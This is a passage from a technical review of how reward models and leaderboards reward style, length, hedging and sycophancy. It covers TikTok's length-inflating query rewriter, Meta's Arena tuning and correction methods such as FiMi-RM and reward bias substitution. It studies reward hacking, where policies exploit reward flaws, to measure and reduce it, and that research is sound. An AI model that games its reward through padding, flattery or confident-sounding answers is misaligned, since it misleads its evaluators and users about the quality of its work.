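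Meta deliberately optimised the experimental version for a leaderboard, whereas OpenAI had not set out to make its models flatter people or talk about goblins. The case is good evidence that style can help win votes, but weak evidence about what happens when a developer tries to improve quality. Meta hasn't explained how it tuned the model. Its developers may have specified emojis and long answers directly, or they may have rewarded the model for winning votes, and the style emerged from training. Only the second approach would resemble the experiments with learned rewards.

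Developers can also do well on a leaderboard by entering many models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Arena let some developers choose which results to publish, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If 27 equally good models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That gain requires no change in style. If the variants differ in style, choosing the winner also selects whatever style voters like, much as best-of-*n* sampling does with individual answers.

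Training on Arena data has a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to Arena. The win rates don't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from practice on similar prompts. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

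### A search tool that learnt to hedge

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest report of length inflation in a deployed system. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model that TikTok researchers built to rewrite queries for a video search engine. When someone searches after watching a video, the model uses the search and the video to write a more specific query. This query helps to rank the results, and users aren't meant to read it.

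The reward came from the search engine's existing relevance model, which scores how well a video matches a query. Roughly, the researchers divided the average score of videos people had clicked by that of videos they had seen and ignored. A good rewrite would raise the first average without raising the second.

During a pilot deployment, the rewrites got slightly longer every week, and the share that hit the 30-token limit rose sharply. The reward and two related measures were still improving. The researchers found the problem because they monitored rewrite length separately from the reward.

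They found two causes. First, the model had learnt to add phrases covering other things the user might have meant. In an invented example, after a wildlife video it might turn "jaguar" into "jaguar hunting in the wild, jaguar facts, jaguar car review". The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared words with a video. Clicked videos typically covered more topics than ignored ones, so the extra phrases raised the clicked videos' scores more.

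Second, the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, because that was all the search engine would use. The cap kept the output short enough to use, but it also meant that a rewrite that would have run much longer received the same score as one that stopped at the limit.

The researchers added a penalty for each cause:

$$r=r_{\text{base}}\times\min\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\times0.98^{\,c}$$

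Here $L$ is the rewrite's length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the cap cut it off and 0 otherwise. A 28-token rewrite that ends on its own loses 0.6% of its reward, and a 30-token one that the cap cuts off loses 2.9%. Training used the two best and two worst of 30 sampled rewrites, so even these small penalties could change which ones the model learned from when several had similar scores.

To test the penalty, the researchers trained two models on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

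| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Average score of clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The main reward that Wen, Sun and colleagues report as improved includes the penalty, which should lower the verbose model's reward by about 2.4% and the less verbose model's by 1.1%. Without the penalty, both would score about 1.37, so the shorter rewrites were about as good by the original reward, and the extra 4.7 tokens had been length inflation.

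Wen, Sun and colleagues compared only one pair of training runs, and they don't report whether the verbose rewrites made searches worse for users. Their evidence about the mechanism is still stronger than in either OpenAI case, because they changed the reward and kept the data the same. A relevance model that gave slightly higher scores for shared words was enough to cause the verbosity, without any human preference for long answers.

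### Overused words

Chatbots also overuse some ordinary words, most famously "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training could be responsible. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B each continue every abstract from the halfway point. The Instruct version had been through post-training, including DPO.

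The Instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The ratios are imprecise because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the collection, but the Instruct model clearly used both words more. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the second halves the human authors wrote.

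Preference training isn't the only difference between the two versions, because the Instruct model had also learnt from example answers. Juzek and Ward considered these an unlikely cause because nobody had shown that such training leads to overuse of particular words. The following year, OpenAI reported goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which weakens that argument.

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer text with these words. They used Llama to write many versions of 50 abstracts from keywords, then chose 30 length-matched pairs in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. Because technology companies often hire labellers in the Global South, they recruited 400 people there, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 ratings. People chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

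In a Bradley-Terry reward model, that preference is worth about 0.1 points. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution would make such abstracts just under three times as likely, a substantial effect for such a slight preference. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, and the 0.1 points cover a whole set of words. Either training was much less constrained than in this example, or Meta's labellers had stronger preferences, or something else contributed. The versions in each pair were also written separately rather than edited from one text, so people may have been responding to other differences.

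The experiment can't explain the overuse of "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every text that contained it or any of 20 other notorious words. They did this because of a public backlash against such words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had already suggested that evaluators may treat "delve" differently from other overused words. A link to preference training is therefore plausible for overused words in general but unproven for "delve".

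### Answer length over time

Apart from the tuned version of Maverick, these reports about chatbots concern tone and vocabulary rather than length. A record of the length of deployed chatbots' answers over time would help fill the gap. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* comes with data that could be used to make one, 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with token counts. It tracks models' scores and the style coefficients over time, but not the length of answers. The coefficients were fairly stable, so voters' measured style preferences gave developers no new reason to change the length of answers during those months.

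Average length would be hard to interpret even with several years of such data. The share of Arena prompts about coding and other hard problems grew over the period LMArena studied, and those prompts may need longer answers. Giving each new model the same prompts on its release date, and checking the answers for substance as well as length, would produce a more useful record. Even then, an outsider couldn't tell whether a change came from the reward, the system prompt or a deliberate decision about style.

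### How common such cases are

The OpenAI and TikTok reports show that rewards cause unintended changes of style in production, and in the goblin and query-rewriting cases the developers traced the behaviour back to the reward. The reports don't show how often this happens, because developers choose which incidents to investigate and publish, and some changes are easier to notice than others. For example, people are more likely to notice a goblin in an answer about tax than an extra sentence in every answer.

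The query rewriter comes closest to providing a rate. TikTok's researchers retrained it 20 times over five months and used automatic checks to decide whether to deploy each new version. Three of the 20 versions would have passed a check based on reward alone, and failed only on measures such as length and the share of rewrites cut off by the cap. That figure comes from one search tool whose reward already included the length penalty.

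## Methods that take style out of the reward

TikTok's researchers could fix their query rewriter with two small penalties because they had worked out what it was exploiting. Developers of general chatbots rarely know that much, so researchers have looked for corrections that don't depend on it. Many of these treat a reward as the sum of two parts,

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(L)$$

where $q$ reflects quality and $b$ is an unearned bonus that depends on the answer's length $L$. Developers see only the sum. If longer answers score higher on average, the cause may be the bonus or better content, and each method has to assume something about how much of the increase to remove.

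### Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest assumption is that every token adds the same bonus. A developer then subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda L$$

Suppose a reward model gives the boiled-egg answers one point for each useful piece of information and 0.1 points for each word. The brief, fuller and padded answers score 1.7, 7.2 and 4.2. A penalty of 0.1 per word restores the right scores of 1, 4 and 1. With half that penalty, the padded answer still scores 1.25 points more than the brief one. With a penalty of 0.25, the brief answer scores higher than the fuller one. You can't tell from the scores alone which penalty is right, and the right value changes with the scale of the reward.

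Singhal and colleagues found that a length penalty worked on only one of three data sets. Penalties are easy to add, though, and developers still use them, as in TikTok's search tool and some GRPO runs on mathematics. They are easiest to justify when the developer wants short answers anyway, because the developer can then set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ according to how short the answers should be and doesn't have to match the reward model's bias.

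### Learning length and quality separately

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to keep length out of a reward model's scores by having a smaller model learn the effect of length instead. They trained a main model with 7 billion parameters and a helper with 560 million on the same preference pairs. They added random noise to the helper's input so that it would learn only crude features such as length. PPO then used only the main model's scores.

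The technique, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' outputs. In its usual form, this adds their score differences inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\Delta s_{\text{main}}+\Delta s_{\text{helper}})$$

Here $\Delta s$ is answer A's score minus answer B's. Suppose longer answers win 80% of the pairs and the helper has learnt this. When the longer answer wins, the helper already gives that result a probability of 0.8, so the pair pushes the untrained main model with a strength of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. When the shorter answer wins, the strength is 0.8. Over 100 pairs, the 80 pushes of 0.2 towards longer answers balance the 20 pushes of 0.8 towards shorter ones, so the main model gets no overall push to favour length.

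Ordinary PPO increased one policy's average answer length from 513 to 689, while PPO with the corrected reward increased it to 586, about 60% less growth. (The paper gives no unit, but answers were capped at 512 tokens, so these are probably characters.) People preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate length bias completely.

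The helper also seems to have learnt something besides length that other reward models score highly. A policy trained on the helper's scores alone gave answers about as long as the ordinary policy's on one set of prompts (713 against 721), yet four of the five reward models used for evaluation gave it higher average scores. The helper may have learnt another bias that those models share, but if it learnt to recognise quality, leaving it out also discarded useful information.

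*ODIN* (2024), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, trains one reward model with two output layers, or heads, using a loss that steers the length signal into one and the quality signal into the other. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. ODIN measures the link between score and length with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which captures only straight-line relationships. For example, if a head scores answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens at 0, 1 and 0, its scores have no correlation with length, even though the middle length scores highest.

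Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove length bias by curating the preference data, and newer corrections have outperformed ODIN in direct comparisons.

### Correcting the scores after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores. The method uses many scored answers to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtracts the average for an answer's length from that answer's reward.

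The estimate comes from LOWESS, a standard smoothing technique. For each answer, LOWESS takes the fraction of the data set closest to it in length, fits a straight line to those answers with more weight on the closest, and uses the line's value at the answer's length. The robust version also gives less weight to outliers. The fraction must be small enough that the bias is nearly constant among those answers, but large enough to include plenty of data.

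The following example applies a simplified version to five invented answers. Each fit uses the three answers nearest in length, including the answer itself, and the weight halves with every 100 tokens of distance. For answer B, the weights on A, B and C are ½, 1 and ½. Because A and C are equally far from B, the line's value at B is the weighted average, $(0.1+1.6+0.7)/2=1.20$. For A, the weights on A, B and C are 1, ½ and ¼, and the line's value at A is 0.32. The last column shows the rewards after subtracting one straight line fitted to all five answers, which ranks them the same way as a length penalty of 0.0042 per token.

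| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Local average | Locally corrected | Straight-line correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| B | 200 | 1.6 | 1.20 | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| C | 300 | 1.4 | 1.65 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| D | 400 | 2.2 | 1.95 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| E | 500 | 2.0 | 2.08 | −0.08 | −0.32 |

D has the highest reward before correction, but B has the highest after either correction because it scores well for its length. The two corrections differ most on A and E. The rewards rise quickly with length and then level off, so a straight line is too high at both ends and makes the shortest and longest answers look worse than they should. With only five answers, each answer's own reward makes up at least half of its local average, so a real correction needs far more data.

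*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that DPO training on the corrected scores improved length-controlled win rates for several combinations of policy and reward model. But the method assumes that average quality is the same at every length. If D and E scored well because they had more content, the correction removes the reward for that content. In the earlier Gaussian example, average reward rises by 0.016 per token, of which 0.010 is the unwanted bonus and 0.006 is real quality. Calibration would subtract the full 0.016, with the same result as that example's third reward, which kept length fixed and gave up some quality.

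*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration can fail to reduce the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and five reward models chose the best. Across the pooled answers to all prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-*n* and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation matters more for them.

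The two figures can differ because some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores than others. Suppose essays average 500 tokens and score 3 points, factual answers average 50 tokens and score 1 point, and length makes no difference within either group. The pooled curve still rises with length, and subtracting it penalises the longer of any two answers to the same prompt. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), calibration reduced the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 61.2%.

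### Fitting the shape of the bias

Local regression can follow a curve, but it works only on finished scores. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a fitted curve to retrain the reward model itself. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model. A small network then sees only each answer's length and learns to produce a number $\hat r(L)$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. The reward model next trains on

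$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\left|\operatorname{corr}\big(r,\hat r(L)\big)\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The extra term penalises any remaining correlation with the curve. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty large enough for short answers would therefore overcorrect long ones. The reward models were trained on one data set of conversations, so the curve may bend at a different length on other data.

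They compared FiMi-RM to ODIN and a length penalty. They used each reward model to relabel 8,000 existing pairs of answers, then trained a policy on the new labels with DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates are against the model before DPO and use AlpacaEval's length correction.

| Reward model | Accuracy when longer answer won | Accuracy when shorter answer won | Policy's average length (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate |
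|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

FiMi-RM shortened answers by nearly a third, and the policy's ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. This is good evidence of an improvement, because a judge that favours length would have penalised the shorter answers. Gemma2-9B gained less, about two points on both win rates. When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, ODIN mainly shifted the choice towards medium-length answers, as one might expect from a method that removes only a linear correlation.

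The overall accuracy of the Qwen reward model stayed at about 70%. FiMi-RM became better at recognising good short answers but worse at recognising good long ones. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, and some of those longer answers were probably better. Zhao, Cai and colleagues question whether human preference is independent of length, since people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

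Fein and colleagues criticise corrections that pool different prompts, including FiMi-RM, which they didn't test. The DPO experiment was a fairly easy test because the reward model labelled existing answers and never scored anything the policy wrote during training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on bold text and lists, repeatedly scoring new answers produced more formatting than training on a fixed batch.

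### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose changing what the reward model computes just before it produces a score. At that point the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$. They collected these lists for correct GSM8K solutions and for longer rewrites of the same solutions, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf p$ that separates verbose answers from concise ones. The correction removes the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

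$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

If the final layer is a weighted sum $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$, removing the verbose direction $\mathbf p$ from $\mathbf h$ changes the score by $-(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p)$. The change is larger for answers that lie further along that direction, and it is zero if the final layer ignored the direction. The method needs no retraining and no assumption about how reward varies with length, but it assumes that a single direction captures the bias and contains little useful information.

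The test measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the concise incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477. An unbiased model should do equally well with concise and verbose solutions.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
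| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's fall from 83.7% to 46.6% is what a successful correction should produce. With concise solutions, DeBERTa was right about half the time, no better than guessing. It did well on verbose solutions only because they were longer than the incorrect ones. Removing the length direction took away that advantage, and the model had no mathematical ability to replace it.

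The four newer models had the opposite problem and often preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction improved all four, though the gain for Skywork's Llama model was within the margin of error. These models were trained on data curated to avoid a preference for long answers, and the curation appears to have overcorrected. Adding a length penalty on the assumption that reward models always favour long answers would have made the problem worse.

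The edit had little effect on general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose from 64 answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, not the newer models.

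On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, the answers chosen after the edit beat those chosen before it for four of the five models. For the AllenAI model, they won only 46% of the time. In this test, the length direction came from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Those answers differed in content as well as length, so the direction may have included some of what made the longer ones better.

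### Hedging and agreement

The same method works on some other features of style. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, and removing a direction for expressed uncertainty eliminated nearly all of that drop. The edit also weakened a reasonable preference for direct correct answers over hedged ones. On mathematics questions it could answer, Skywork's Llama model always scored the direct answer higher before the edit, but did so only 60% of the time afterwards.

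Sycophancy was harder to remove. On the same kind of questions, the edit made the AllenAI model less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion after it had answered wrongly (96% before, 28% after) and more likely to give in to a wrong suggestion (76% before, 89% after). Fein and colleagues conclude that the representation of agreement overlaps with useful information, so the edit can't remove one without the other.

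They also found that rewards correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. They expect a simple edit of this kind to fail on this preference too, because it is mixed up with content and varies between prompts.

### Putting the penalty into DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), by Park, Rafailov and colleagues, therefore adds a length term to the objective from which DPO is derived. If we replace $r$ with $r-\alpha L$ in the exact solution and solve for the reward, we get $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\alpha L$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The loss for a pair becomes

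$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha(L_w-L_l)\right)$$

The last term accounts for part of the labellers' preference by length, which leaves less for the policy to learn. In the earlier DPO example, labellers preferred a 400-token answer to a 200-token one in 60 pairs out of 100. With $\alpha=0.002$, the length term is +0.4 when the longer answer wins and −0.4 when it loses. At the start of training, each of the 60 pairs pushes towards longer answers with a strength of about 0.4, and each of the other 40 pushes towards shorter ones with about 0.6, so the two groups cancel out. Without the term, every pair would push with a strength of 0.5 and answers would get longer.

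Park, Rafailov and colleagues report a meaningful improvement in length-controlled performance. Their method has the same weaknesses as an ordinary length penalty. If labellers chose the longer answer because it was more useful, the term cancels that preference too, and one value of $\alpha$ has to suit every prompt.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later variant that changes how the loss calculates an answer's likelihood. The paper reports answers 10–40% shorter than those from existing methods, with better performance.

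### Training judges on attractive wrong answers

Retraining on flipped pairs changed reward models' preferences by giving them examples in which the answer with the feature loses. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 12 biases at once, including biases towards length, attractive formatting, confidence, emotional tone and citations. For the style biases, GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers to existing prompts, each with a subtle error and a strong display of one of the style features. GPT-4o then checked that the original preferred answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the examples.

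The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, first learnt from a small set of reasoning written by GPT-4o. It was then trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, minus 0.5 if the reply had the wrong format. The reward therefore depended on a known label rather than another judge's opinion.

They also trained reward models with a loss that compares the preferred answer with several rejected ones at once:

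$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the preferred answer's score, $s^-$ is the ordinary rejected answer's score, and the $\tilde s_i$ are the scores of the attractive wrong answers. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores. The loss is low only when the preferred answer outscores all the others, however polished they are.

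Most of the style tests involved rewriting the better answer to weaken a feature and the worse answer to display it, then counting how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained without the biased examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
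| Trained with them | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The biased examples roughly halved the reversals, so ordinary practice at judging can't explain the whole improvement. But the trained judge did better on the altered pairs, where a feature had been moved into the worse answer, than on the originals. If it had only learnt to ignore style, its accuracy should have been about the same on both. It may have learnt to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, because in training they usually appeared in wrong ones. Rewriting could also have made some pairs easier, so a better test would put the feature in the *better* answer and see whether accuracy falls.

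Training on the biased examples also lowered the judge's agreement with the correct labels on all four general benchmarks, by between 0.7 and 3.7 points compared with the same training on ordinary data. Those losses came from using one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. Using equal numbers increased them to between 5 and 8 points without making the judge any less biased. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges on fixed pairs and didn't train a policy with them.

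### Rewards that leave less room for style

Another option is a reward that style can barely influence. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a padded solution the same score as a plain one. If every answer in a GRPO group is right, they all receive an advantage of zero, so none is reinforced for its style.

Aspects of an answer that such a reward doesn't check can still change. Answers grew longer in the mathematics experiments, and explanations grew shorter in Meta's moderation experiments.

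Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended questions, with a judge deciding whether an answer meets each item. For the egg question, a rubric might list the four pieces of information in the fuller answer, which would score 4, while the brief and padded answers would each score 1. Unlike a length correction, this rubric separates the two 32-word answers. But rubrics also reward coverage, so unless a rubric has an item for leaving out unnecessary material, a policy can score higher by telling readers things they didn't want to know.

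The judge is usually a language model, so style can still affect the score. GRPO can amplify even a small effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four answers all deserve 0.80, but the judge gives 0.82 to the two with headings. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those for right and wrong answers in the earlier example. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01.

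In the 2026 rubric experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, most policies learnt to exploit a flaw of this kind. The researchers had added the flaw themselves, so their results show how policies respond to a large, consistent flaw, not how often real rubric judges have one.

Meta's moderation experiments give more reason to think rubrics can help, since the best results came from a reward that included one. That reward also included a target length, so we can't tell whether the rubric alone would have kept the explanations from collapsing. Judging every rubric item in a single reply may also bring back a general preference for one answer, as may have happened in Feuer and colleagues' test. Separate calls for each item would reduce that risk but use more compute.

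### What each method assumes

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | A coefficient | Every token adds the same unearned reward | Trained policies (PPO and DPO) |
| Product of experts | A small second model | A weak model with noisy input learns only the bias | Trained policies (PPO) |
| ODIN | A second output head | Quality has no straight-line link with length | Trained policies (reinforcement learning and DPO) |
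| Local regression | Scores for many answers | Average quality is the same at every length | Trained policies (DPO) and selection from 64 answers |
| FiMi-RM | A small network and retraining | Anything length predicts about the reward is bias | Trained policies (DPO) and selection from 8 answers |
| Removing a direction | Examples of long and short answers | One direction holds the bias and little else | Fixed answers and selection from 64 |
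| Length-regularised DPO | A coefficient | Every token adds the same unearned preference | Trained policies (DPO) |
| Bias-aware judge training | Attractive wrong answers | The features are irrelevant to quality | Fixed pairs |
| Checkable answers | An answer key or a test program | The check covers what matters | Trained policies (GRPO) |
| Rubrics | A list of points and a judge | The list covers what the reader wants | Trained policies (GRPO) |

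Selection is a limited form of optimisation. By the best-of-*n* formula, choosing from 8 answers shifts the output distribution about 1.2 nats from the policy's, and choosing from 64 shifts it about 3.2. The policy's weights stay the same, so it can't respond to a correction by learning a new way to write.

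## Whether a correction removes a bias or moves it

Most of these methods correct for one feature, usually length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a developer removes the reward for one feature, training may push the policy further toward another. They call this reward bias substitution and argue that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it.

Those tests use a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench. A developer measures how strongly the reward depends on length, subtracts that dependence, and checks that it is gone. Training then moves the policy towards answers that may be quite different from those in the set.

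### How removing one reward can increase another feature

In the Gaussian model, removing a reward for length can make answers more confident. Suppose a reward model gives one point per standard deviation of length and one per standard deviation of expressed confidence, with $\beta=1$. Longer answers from the reference policy tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Training then raises confidence by half a standard deviation, because the reward for confidence adds 1 and the reward for length subtracts 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by a full standard deviation, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

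Some evidence supports both links in this example. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang, Das and Zhang, who found that models can write longer answers when they are uncertain. They also cite Leng, Huang and colleagues, who found that reward models score an answer higher when it states a higher numerical confidence.

If the correlation had been +0.5, removing the reward for length would have lowered confidence instead. In this model, correcting for length therefore increases another rewarded feature only if the two features are negatively correlated in the reference policy's answers.

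### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask how the policies differ in true reward (the quality the developer wants) and whether they differ in any spurious feature other than the corrected one. A feature is spurious if it doesn't help predict the average true reward on the fixed set once you know the prompt and the answer's other features.

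| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Substitution is broader than its name suggests, because it includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. For example, a length correction that also made answers less overconfident would count as substitution unless quality rose.

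The outcome can also depend on which fixed set the developer uses. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the slope of the reward against length differs between shorter and longer answers. A correction fitted to answers of ordinary length subtracts a reward for length and quality falls, whereas one fitted to much shorter answers adds a reward for length and quality rises.

### What a fixed set can't show

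By the main theorem, the same correction can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference policy. The fixed set, the reward, the correction, the true reward and $\beta$ are the same in all four cases, so any score computed on the fixed set is also the same, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in it.

The proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the proxy reward is the sum of all three. The features are uncorrelated in the fixed set, so the correction removes only length from the sum. In the reference policies, however, length correlates differently with the other two features. With $\beta=1$, removing the length reward has these effects.

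| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in both middle rows, so in the proof's example of substitution the policy exploits confidence less than before. The harm comes entirely from the link between length and quality.

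The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates the others, and that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this last assumption may not hold for real text, since a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks.

The result depends on the fixed set differing from the reference policy's own answers. If the set is a sample of those answers and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

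Despite the theorem, a fixed test can predict a policy's behaviour fairly well without guaranteeing it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the results of 0.75 under best-of-*n* and 0.61 under PPO.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the developer only has to find the right cell in the table of outcomes. The theorem also applies to DPO, because it requires only the two policies. It is hard to use in practice because nobody has the true reward or a complete list of spurious features.

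### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each version with four random seeds for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, and capped answers at 256 tokens during training.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from each of MMLU and TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answer with the reference answer. They measured sycophancy as how often a model gave up a right answer when the user questioned it. The table gives averages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

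| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Right answers given up | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

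With the larger penalty, answers got shorter, stated confidence rose slightly and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not clearly change. Stated confidence became a worse guide to accuracy. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

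Whether the penalty was correcting a bias is less clear, because unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, or 6%, which left little length inflation to remove. The smaller penalty brought answers slightly below their starting length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to having only four seeds. The clear harm came from the larger penalty, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's preference for length. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pushing a model to be brief than about removing length inflation.

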